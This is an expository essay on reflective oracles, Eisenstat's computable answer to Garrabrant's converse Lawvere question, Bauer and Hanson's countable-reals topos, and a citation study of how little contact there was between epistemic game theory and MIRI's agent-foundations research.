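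- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O always answers 1.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O always answers 0.

If M always halts and outputs 0 or 1, these conditions determine O's answer unless M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, in which case O may give either answer with any probability. If M sometimes runs forever, the conditions leave O's answer open in more cases.

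These conditions explain the coin flip in the earlier example of a machine M that contradicts the oracle. M queries O on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 1/2, O would always answer 1 and M would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, O would always answer 0 and M would always output 1. The probability is therefore exactly 1/2. If the query used 0.7 instead of 1/2, M would output 1 with probability 0.7, and O would answer 1 with probability 0.3.

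O's answer can depend on the program as well as on the program's probability of outputting 1. O could answer 1 every time about a program that just flips a fair coin, even though that program and M both output 1 with probability 1/2. A program can use O to switch sharply between two actions at 1/2 because what it does at exactly 1/2 is not a fixed function of the probability.

Fallenstein and colleagues used this to build agents that choose the action with the higher expected payoff. In Matching Pennies, the first player wins if the coins match, and otherwise the second wins. The first player asks whether the second shows heads with probability above 1/2, and shows heads if so. The second asks whether the first shows tails with probability above 1/2, and also shows heads if so. If the second player showed heads more than half the time, the first would always show heads, so the second would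 always show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming the second shows heads less than half the time leads to a contradiction in the same way, so it must show heads exactly half the time. A similar argument applies to the first player, so the two play the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. In the earlier game where Ann and Bob each get 1 for up and left or for down and right, one oracle leads them to play up and left, and another leads them to play down and right. They can coordinate without communicating only because they share an oracle.

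### Completing a program that may never halt

Programs that consult O may still run forever, so a table of their outputs has blanks, as in the halting problem. Eisenstat's totalizing lemma fills the blanks by giving a computable way to turn any program into a completed program that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. The completed program outputs each value with at least the probability that the original did.

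No such method exists for ordinary deterministic programs, because filling their blanks would bring back the contradiction from the halting problem.

The completed program carries out a randomised binary search. It starts with the interval [0, 1] and repeats these steps, where r is the midpoint of the current interval [p, q]:

1. Ask O whether the original program outputs 1 with probability greater than r.
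2. Flip a fair coin.
3. On heads, halt and output the oracle's answer.
4. On tails, continue with [r, q] if the answer was 1, or with [p, r] if it was 0.

Each round ends the search with probability 1/2, so the completed program halts with probability 1, after two rounds on average.

Consider a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never halts. O must answer 1 at any midpoint below 0.3 and 0 at any midpoint above 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. From 0.3 to 0.8, it may give either answer. Suppose it answers 0 whenever it has a choice.

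| Interval | Midpoint | Answer | Probability of having output 1 | Probability of having output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.5 | 0 (free) | 0 | 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.25 | 1 (forced) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.375 | 0 (free) | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| [0.25, 0.375] | 0.3125 | 0 (free) | 0.25 | 0.6875 |
| [0.25, 0.3125] | 0.28125 | 1 (forced) | 0.28125 | 0.6875 |

The last two columns give the totals after each round. The probability of having output 1 is always the left end of the next interval, and the probability of having output 0 is 1 minus its right end. The intervals converge to 0.3, so the completed program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. If O returned 1 whenever either answer was allowed, the intervals would converge to 0.8 instead.

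No pattern of answers leads outside this range. The right end of the interval moves only to a midpoint where O answered 0, so it never drops below 0.3. The left end moves only to a midpoint where O answered 1, so it never rises above 0.8. If O answers at random, the probability of outputting 1 is an average of numbers between 0.3 and 0.8, so it also lies in this range.

If the original program always halts, the range is a single number. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7 therefore keeps these probabilities when completed.

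### A table with every permitted policy

A map g from the natural numbers to [0, 1] is oracle-computable if some program with access to O always halts and, on each input n, outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 otherwise. We number the programs and let f(i, n) be the probability that the completed version of program i outputs 1 on input n. The table f is oracle-computable, because a single program can take i and n, complete program i and run the result on n.

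Eisenstat's main theorem is that every oracle-computable map g is a row of this table. Let i be the number of a program that computes g. The totalizing lemma shows that f(i, n) is at least g(n) and that 1 − f(i, n) is at least 1 − g(n), so f(i, n) = g(n) for every n.

The usual diagonal argument now produces a fixed point instead of a contradiction. Let program c take a number n, run the completed version of program n on n, and output the opposite bit. Completed programs always halt, so c does too, and completing c doesn't change its output probabilities. If c outputs 1 with probability v when run on its own number, then v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2.

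A contrarian policy that never randomises, like the one that ruled out agents represented as infinite strings, would still cause a contradiction, so Eisenstat's theorem implies that no such policy is oracle-computable. A program can approximate one by repeatedly running the completed version of program n on input n and going against the majority result, but there is always some chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

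The ubiquitous version of the theorem follows from the recursion theorem. Suppose that an oracle-computable rule e assigns a policy to each program.

1. For each i, let s(i) be a program that always halts and follows the policy that e assigns to program i. We can compute s(i) from i.
2. By the recursion theorem, some program i behaves in the same way as program s(i).
3. Program i therefore always halts, so completing it changes nothing, and row i is the policy that e assigns to program i.

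With the assignment that Garrabrant used, this program is FairBot. When it plays against a program A, it runs the completed version of A on FairBot's own number and outputs the result. When it plays against a copy of itself, some reflective oracles make the two copies always cooperate, and others make them always defect.

The argument against ubiquity in metric spaces does not apply here, because programs numbered 0, 1, 2, … do not need a topology. Cantor's argument does not apply either, because the maps must be oracle-computable.

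### Brouwer's theorem from Kakutani's

Eisenstat used his table to derive Brouwer's theorem in any finite dimension m. Let h be a continuous map from the cube [0, 1]ᵐ to itself.

1. Choose an oracle that records, for each box with rational corners, which rational intervals contain the coordinates of h on that box. A program with this oracle can compute h in the sense that the proof needs.
2. Take a reflective oracle for programs that can also consult the oracle from step 1. By the main theorem, lists of m programs give a table whose rows are all the oracle-computable maps from the natural numbers to the cube.
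3. Apply h to each entry on the diagonal. The resulting map is oracle-computable, so it is some row i, and the entry in row i and column i is a fixed point of h.

The last step is Lawvere's proof, but the derivation is circular, as Eisenstat says. The proof that reflective oracles exist relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. Kakutani's theorem is about a rule F that assigns to each point x of a compact convex set K a nonempty convex subset F(x) of K. If the set of pairs (x, y) with y in F(x) is closed, then some x lies in F(x). Brouwer's theorem is the special case in which each F(x) contains a single point.

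The contrarian program M shows why the proof needs sets of values. If O answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The reflective conditions then restrict the probability that O answers 1 to the following set:

- F(x) = {1} if x is below 1/2.
- F(x) = [0, 1] if x is 1/2.
- F(x) = {0} if x is above 1/2.

The only x in F(x) is 1/2. If F(1/2) contained only 0 or only 1, there would be no such x.

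Fallenstein and colleagues apply an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to all programs at once. Each point of K specifies the probability that O answers 1 to each question, and also gives each program M a value v(M) representing its probability of outputting 1. F requires O to answer 1 when v(M) is above p and 0 when it is below. It also requires v(M) to equal the average value of the programs that M can become after one step of computation, weighted by their probabilities. A point x that lies in F(x) gives a reflective oracle.

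For the earlier program that sometimes never halts, v(M) must be between 0.3 and 0.8. With an oracle constructed this way, the completed program outputs 1 with probability v(M), because O's answers switch from 1 to 0 at v(M).

Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof for some finite sets of questions, using the existence of Nash equilibria. But the existence of Nash equilibria is usually proved with Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem too. Any independent proof that the reflective oracles in step 2 exist would also prove Brouwer's theorem.

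### What Eisenstat's answer leaves out

Eisenstat claimed to solve the converse Lawvere problem only "in spirit". He wrote that the topological questions remained open, but that he found the computable version equally satisfying for studying agents that reason about one another. His theorem is therefore compatible with McCallum's claim that no converse Lawvere space exists.

Eisenstat's table includes only countably many of the uncountably many maps from the natural numbers to [0, 1], and it doesn't define what it means for two agents to be close together. This may not matter much for Garrabrant's purposes. Continuity served to limit how sharply agents respond to one another, and computation with a reflective oracle limits their responses in a different way. With a reflective oracle, an agent can even always play a best reply in Matching Pennies, which no continuous policy can do.

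The oracle is also not computable, which is a more serious limitation. Suppose an ordinary program could compute the probability of each of O's answers to any chosen precision. Completed programs rarely run for many rounds, so the program could also compute f(n, n) to within 0.1. It could then output 1 if its estimate was below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. It would output 1 only when f(n, n) was below 0.6, and 0 only when f(n, n) was above 0.4, so its output would never equal f(n, n). But because the program is computable, it must have a row in the table, and when n is the number of that row, its output must equal f(n, n).

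Some reflective oracles can still be approximated in a weaker sense. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses oracles that are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but with no way to tell how close they are. The paper uses them to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who are uncertain which strategies in the class their opponents use. This makes the oracles useful in theory, but an agent that has to act by a deadline cannot know whether its current estimate is good enough.

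Eisenstat also did not give a category in which his theorem is an instance of Lawvere's hypothesis. When a reader suggested that the result was really the "utm property" of recursion theory, named after the universal Turing machine, he agreed and added that he had not exactly defined a category. This leaves no gap in his proof of fixed points, because Lawvere's argument needs only the altered diagonal to be a permitted map, and Eisenstat proves this directly. In a suitable category, [0, 1]^ℕ, where ℕ is the set of natural numbers, would be a genuine function space, and the table would be an arrow onto it. Eisenstat expected something like an effective topos to be such a category, but left this for future work.

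### A category where Lawvere's theorem applies

A topos is a category with function spaces and enough other structure to interpret ordinary mathematical statements, although its internal logic may lack the law of excluded middle. In the effective topos, every map from the natural numbers to themselves is computable. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a different topos, in which there is a surjection from the natural numbers onto [0, 1]^ℕ. Lawvere's theorem then directly gives Brouwer's theorem inside the topos, in every finite dimension and for the infinite-dimensional cube [0, 1]^ℕ.

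The effective topos itself cannot contain such a surjection. If it did, grouping the terms of each sequence into pairs would give a surjection onto the maps from ℕ to the square [0, 1]², and by Lawvere's theorem every map from the square to itself would have a fixed point. But Bauer and Hanson cite a result of V. P. Orevkov which implies that the effective topos contains a map from the square to itself with no fixed point.

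Giving the programs in the effective topos an ordinary oracle does not make the real numbers countable. In a 2026 talk, *Topology in the topos of countable reals*, Bauer and Hanson explain that the resulting topos still satisfies countable choice, the principle that one can choose an element from each set in an infinite list of nonempty sets. Cantor's first proof that the real numbers are uncountable, from 1874, therefore still works. The proof goes through a list of numbers and shrinks an interval at each step to exclude the next one. If that number is near the middle, either side of the interval will do, and by countable choice we can pick a side each time.

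Bauer and Hanson avoid this by using a sequence μ of numbers in [0, 1] that Joseph Miller constructed in 2004. A program can read μ only through binary digits, and some numbers have two binary expansions. For example, 1/2 is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…. In Miller's sequence, if program n computes the same number whichever expansions it reads, then that number is μ(n).

Suppose program n, a version of the contrarian program, reads the first binary digit of μ(n) and computes the number 0 if the digit is 1, and the number 1 if it is 0. If μ(n) were above 1/2, the first digit would always be 1, so the program would compute 0 and μ(n) would have to be 0. If μ(n) were below 1/2, the same reasoning would require it to be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so μ(n) is 1/2, which has two binary expansions with different first digits. The program computes a different number from each, so the choice of expansion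 plays the same role as the reflective oracle's coin flip.

The topos also passes Garrabrant's test with the circle. It contains a surjection from the natural numbers onto the circle, but none from the natural numbers onto the maps from the natural numbers to the circle, because some rotations of the circle have no fixed points.

This construction provides the kind of category that Eisenstat wanted, but with Miller's sequence in place of a reflective oracle. Bauer and Hanson cite neither Eisenstat nor the work on reflective oracles, and they do not show that Eisenstat's oracle-computable maps belong to a topos like theirs. Their derivation of Brouwer's theorem is also circular as a proof of the ordinary theorem, since Miller's sequence comes from a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem. Their topos does not settle Garrabrant's topological question either. The surjection exists inside the topos,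 where the law of excluded middle does not hold, and Bauer and Hanson could not determine whether every map from the real numbers to themselves is continuous there.

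## Whether the theorem connected game theory and AI safety research

Two groups can use the same theorem without knowing of each other, so shared mathematics alone does not show that Lawvere's theorem connected game theory with AI safety research. Bauer and Hanson, for example, did not cite Eisenstat. Better evidence would be researchers in one field citing the other field's work on the theorem, using a result from it, writing a paper with someone who produced it, or at least attending the same conferences. A borrowed result is stronger evidence than a citation, because people often cite papers that made no difference to their own work. Attending the same conferences is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the two groups could have met.

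Almost no evidence of this kind links Abramsky and Zvesper's paper to the work around MIRI. The two fields did have contact, mostly through older game theory that does not involve Lawvere's theorem.

### What each side cited

None of the four main works on the safety side cites Brandenburger and Keisler or Abramsky and Zvesper. The table compares the reference lists of these four works with that of the 2012 version of Abramsky and Zvesper's paper, which cites 25 works.

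| Work | Works cited | Cites Lawvere | In common with Abramsky and Zvesper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015 | 19 | No | None |
| Eisenstat, 2017 | 7 | Yes | Lawvere's 1969 paper |
| *Embedded Agency*, 2019 | 63 | No | None |
| McCallum, 2020 | 3 | Yes | Lawvere's 1969 paper |

Eisenstat also cites Jaap van Oosten's 2008 book on realizability, the subject that includes the effective topos. Abramsky and Zvesper had cited van Oosten's lecture notes on category theory. This overlap shows only that both drew on the same branch of logic.

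Garrabrant's original post has no reference list. He states Lawvere's theorem in Lawvere's own terms, for a cartesian closed category and a point-surjective map, and does not mention relations or beliefs. He thanks eleven people, mostly by first name, and none of them appears to have worked on the paradox.

The dates make it unlikely that Abramsky and Zvesper cited AI safety research. The journal version of their paper came out in April 2015, before the paper on reflective oracles and two years before Garrabrant's question. They could have cited earlier work from MIRI, such as a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on self-modifying agents and Löb's theorem, but they had no particular reason to. The MaRDI portal, an index of mathematical research, lists 19 of the 23 works cited in the journal version, none of which is about AI safety.

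### Who has cited Abramsky and Zvesper since

Anyone at MIRI could have cited the paper after 2015, so later citations are a better test. The ones that turn up come from logic and mathematics:

- Karimi cites both Lawvere and the 2015 version in the work on a paradox without self-reference.
- Higuchi cites the 2015 version in the survey of Lawvere's theorem.
- *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* restates a version of the paradox for many agents, apparently Abramsky and Zvesper's, in its own modal language.

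The last of these, from September 2026, is about whether the paradox is of the same kind as G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining", which can be true but which nobody can coherently believe. It traces the impossible belief in the many-agent version to a diagonal argument like Russell's. This question is from the philosophy of belief and does not involve AI.

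Higuchi's survey is the only work found that cites both lines of research, since its reference list also includes McCallum's preprint. McCallum names MIRI as the source of the problem and suggests that MIRI might explore it further. Garrabrant's question therefore reached the mathematical literature on Lawvere's theorem, but a mathematician surveying the theorem, rather than a game theorist or a safety researcher, brought it together with the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox in one bibliography.

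Searches found no AI safety work that cites Abramsky and Zvesper's paper. A web search for the name of the paradox together with LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of this research appears, found no forum page about it. A search for papers since 2023 on Lawvere and AI safety found none that cites the paper. These searches were not exhaustive, and no complete citation index was available. MaRDI lists only one related item for each of the paper's 2012 and 2015 versions, but its list is incomplete, since Karimi and Higuchi both cite the 2015 version.

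The list of citing works also includes no economics papers. Abramsky and Zvesper hoped to examine how game theorists use completeness to justify their predictions, but the people who cited their paper were mostly interested in the paradox or in Lawvere's theorem.

### The game theory that did reach MIRI

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to contribute to game theory itself. In the classical theory, a game has an explicit list of players, but they write that in the real world players are "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". They wanted each agent to treat the others as an ordinary part of its environment, and they quote the game theorist Ken Binmore to explain why this is hard.

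In 1987, Binmore considered players that are Turing machines and that exchange their Gödel numbers, the codes for their programs, before the game starts, so that each knows every detail of the other's design. A universal machine can use this information to simulate its opponent perfectly, but according to Binmore it cannot do so and also take part in the game. Fallenstein and colleagues add that an oracle for the halting problem would not help, because a player with such an oracle could predict any ordinary machine but not, in general, another player with the same oracle.

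A diagonal argument by the game theorist Binmore therefore did enter MIRI's research, and reflective oracles were a response to the problem it raises. But Binmore's argument comes from Turing and concerns what players can compute about each other's actions, whereas Brandenburger and Keisler's concerns which beliefs about each other's beliefs can occur together. A reader could follow the work from Binmore to reflective oracles without encountering Brandenburger and Keisler's argument.

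Fallenstein and colleagues also compare their work with an account of equilibrium by the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. On this account, an action is ratifiable if it is still the best choice after the agent takes into account what choosing it reveals. In Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, a player who settles on heads learns that the opponent has predicted heads and will show tails, so heads no longer looks best. Deciding by a coin toss, however, is ratifiable. The conditions on a reflective oracle similarly force players who would otherwise keep changing their minds to randomise.

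Research on learning in repeated games also connects the two fields. *Embedded Agency* cites a 1993 paper in *Econometrica* by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. They proved that players who learn about one another come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability to what the others will actually do. This condition is hard to meet for a large class of strategies, because the best reply to uncertainty over the whole class may lie outside it. *Embedded Agency* also cites a 2016 paper in which Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve this problem.

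The grain of truth problem resembles the search for a complete belief structure. In both, the players' beliefs must cover a collection of possibilities that includes the players themselves, and a diagonal argument limits how large that collection can be. MIRI researchers therefore worked on a problem closely related to completeness, but they took it from the theory of learning rather than epistemic logic.

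More recent work connecting game theory and AI safety has also concerned subjects other than Lawvere's theorem. Filan (2023) interviewed Caspar Oesterheld about how to get powerful AI systems to cooperate and avoid pointless conflict. Oesterheld was then a doctoral student of Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University and assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab there. *Embedded Agency* cites a 2017 post of his on decision theory.

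### People and conferences

No author appears on both the game theory and the AI safety papers, and no joint paper is known. The closest to a shared venue is LORI, a workshop series on logic, rationality and interaction. Fallenstein and colleagues published a five-page version of their paper in the proceedings of LORI's October 2015 meeting in Taipei. Abramsky and Zvesper had presented their work at LOFT, a different conference on overlapping topics.

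Wesley Holliday, one of the three editors of the Taipei proceedings, wrote a draft about the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox with Pacuit the following year. So at least one logician interested in the paradox had some contact with MIRI's work on players who reason about each other. Nothing suggests that he discussed the paradox with the authors, and they did not present their paper as an application of Lawvere's theorem.

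Garrabrant thanks Qiaochu Yuan for pointing out the connection to Lawvere's theorem. A commenter on Garrabrant's post also credits Yuan with suggesting they look at domain theory. Both ideas therefore came from a mathematician's general knowledge, and there is no sign that epistemic game theory played a part.

### Two shared sources

Both groups drew on domain theory, and in particular on retractions. A retraction is a map from one space to another that undoes some map in the opposite direction. Abramsky and Zvesper noted that a retraction from types onto permitted predicates would be enough for a complete belief structure, even if types and predicates did not match one to one. Garrabrant's commenters hoped to get a converse Lawvere space from a retraction of a domain onto [0, 1].

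The method worked for Abramsky and Zvesper because they could restrict the predicates to a kind that domain theory handles well. Garrabrant had already settled on [0, 1] with its usual topology, which does not fit inside the standard domains in the required way.

Abramsky is an authority on domain theory and wrote a long handbook chapter on it with Achim Jung in 1994. A reader who followed up the suggestion could easily have come across his name. It is unknown whether anyone did, or whether it led them to the paper on the paradox.

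The other shared source is *Self-Reference and Fixed Points*, a 1984 paper by the mathematician Jorge Soto-Andrade and the biologist Francisco Varela. It extends Lawvere's theorem, and the two groups turned to it for different reasons.

Abramsky and Zvesper cite it in connection with very weak point-surjectivity, their weaker version of Lawvere's hypothesis. The weaker hypothesis was useful because they wanted to assume as little as possible about Ann and Bob.

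A commenter on Garrabrant's post instead wanted the paper's converse of the theorem, which is that if every map from B to itself has a fixed point, then some object A has a point-surjective map onto B^A. According to the commenter, Soto-Andrade and Varela prove a result of this kind for ordered sets and mention the case of [0, 1] as an unsolved problem. If so, a very similar question had been in print for more than thirty years when Garrabrant posed his.

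The commenter hoped to adapt the construction to [0, 1] but warned that the paper uses a different notion of continuity. Any converse needs some restriction of this kind, because Trimble's result about maps to {0, 1} rules out one that covers all order-preserving maps.

Higuchi also cites the 1984 paper. Anyone who wants to go beyond Lawvere's original statement would naturally look there, so the shared citation does not suggest that either group learned of the paper from the other.

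### What each group wanted from the theorem

Abramsky and Zvesper began with a contradiction and used Lawvere's theorem to explain why it took the form it did. The two players' beliefs combine into one square table, and the contradiction follows because the theorem would then require negation to have a fixed point, which it doesn't.

Garrabrant listed the properties he wanted a space of agents to have and asked whether any space had them. He used Lawvere's theorem to rule out proposals that could not work, and he hoped to use its proof in the forward direction to obtain fixed points. Eisenstat's post opens with Gödel's 1946 remark about computable functions that "the diagonal procedure does not lead outside the defined notion". Ordinary programs avoid the diagonal contradiction because a program may never halt, which leaves its output undefined. Eisenstat presents reflective oracles as a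 second way to avoid it.

The work in game theory and the work in AI safety differ in emphasis. Abramsky and Zvesper also constructed structures that avoid the paradox, and Garrabrant's question led to several proofs that whole classes of spaces lack the property he asked about. Each group had to restrict the rows of a table until the diagonal argument no longer applied.

One of Abramsky and Zvesper's constructions answers a two-valued version of Garrabrant's question. In this version, {0, 1} replaces [0, 1], and a map to {0, 1} is continuous if the points it sends to 1 form a closed set. The closed sets of {0, 1} itself are ∅, {1} and {0, 1}. The identity and the two constant maps are continuous, but negation is not, because the only point it sends to 1 is 0, and {0} is not closed. Every continuous map from {0, 1} to itself therefore has a fixed point, so Lawvere's theorem does not rule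 out such a construction.

In the Stone space construction for one player with beliefs about her own states, every closed set of states is assumed by some state. Let E(x, y) be 1 if state x considers state y possible, and 0 otherwise. This table is continuous, and each continuous map from the space to {0, 1} is one of its rows.

The same space does not work for [0, 1], because in a Stone space, as in the space of infinite strings, a continuous policy that takes only the values 0 and 1 can differ from the diagonal at every agent. So Garrabrant's commenters could not have taken their answer from the literature on beliefs. They could have found a worked example there of what they were looking for, for a simpler set of values, but nobody in the discussion mentioned one.

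### Why there was so little contact

Nobody on either side seems to have written about the lack of contact, so any explanation has to be inferred from the work itself.

The difference in questions probably explains most of it. Abramsky and Zvesper's main technical step combines Ann's beliefs about Bob with Bob's beliefs about Ann. Garrabrant's agents all come from one space and observe one another, so he had a square table from the start. Abramsky and Zvesper point out that for a single player, the paradox is the relational form of Lawvere's theorem. Someone who already knew the theorem would have found little in the reduction to help with Garrabrant's problem. The reduction would have been more relevant if he had asked about two kinds of agent, each observing only the other kind.

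The use of relations in one field and probabilities in the other is a weaker explanation. In slides for a talk on their paper, Abramsky and Zvesper note that the real applications in game theory involve probabilities, and that Brandenburger and Keisler used relations to bring out the core of their argument. Game theorists were therefore as interested in probabilities as Garrabrant was. But in epistemic game theory, probabilities usually describe how strongly one player believes something about another, whereas in Garrabrant's problem they describe how an agent randomises its own action. A result about beliefs would have needed some translation before it applied to randomised actions.

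Where the two groups published may also have played a part, mainly by making the safety research harder for game theorists to find. Brandenburger and Keisler wrote for a logic journal, while Garrabrant and Eisenstat posted on a specialist web forum that few game theorists are likely to have read. But safety researchers had easy access to Abramsky and Zvesper's paper, which had been free online since 2010, and the participants in Garrabrant's discussion were willing to read journal articles as old as Soto-Andrade and Varela's.

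None of this rules out an uncited influence. Much of what shaped Garrabrant's question came from conversation, and without his acknowledgement, readers of the post could not tell that Yuan had suggested Lawvere's theorem. Similarly, Yanofsky described the paradox three years before Brandenburger and Keisler published it, because he had learned of it from Brandenburger. If someone at MIRI had heard about the paradox in this way, the reference lists might not show it.
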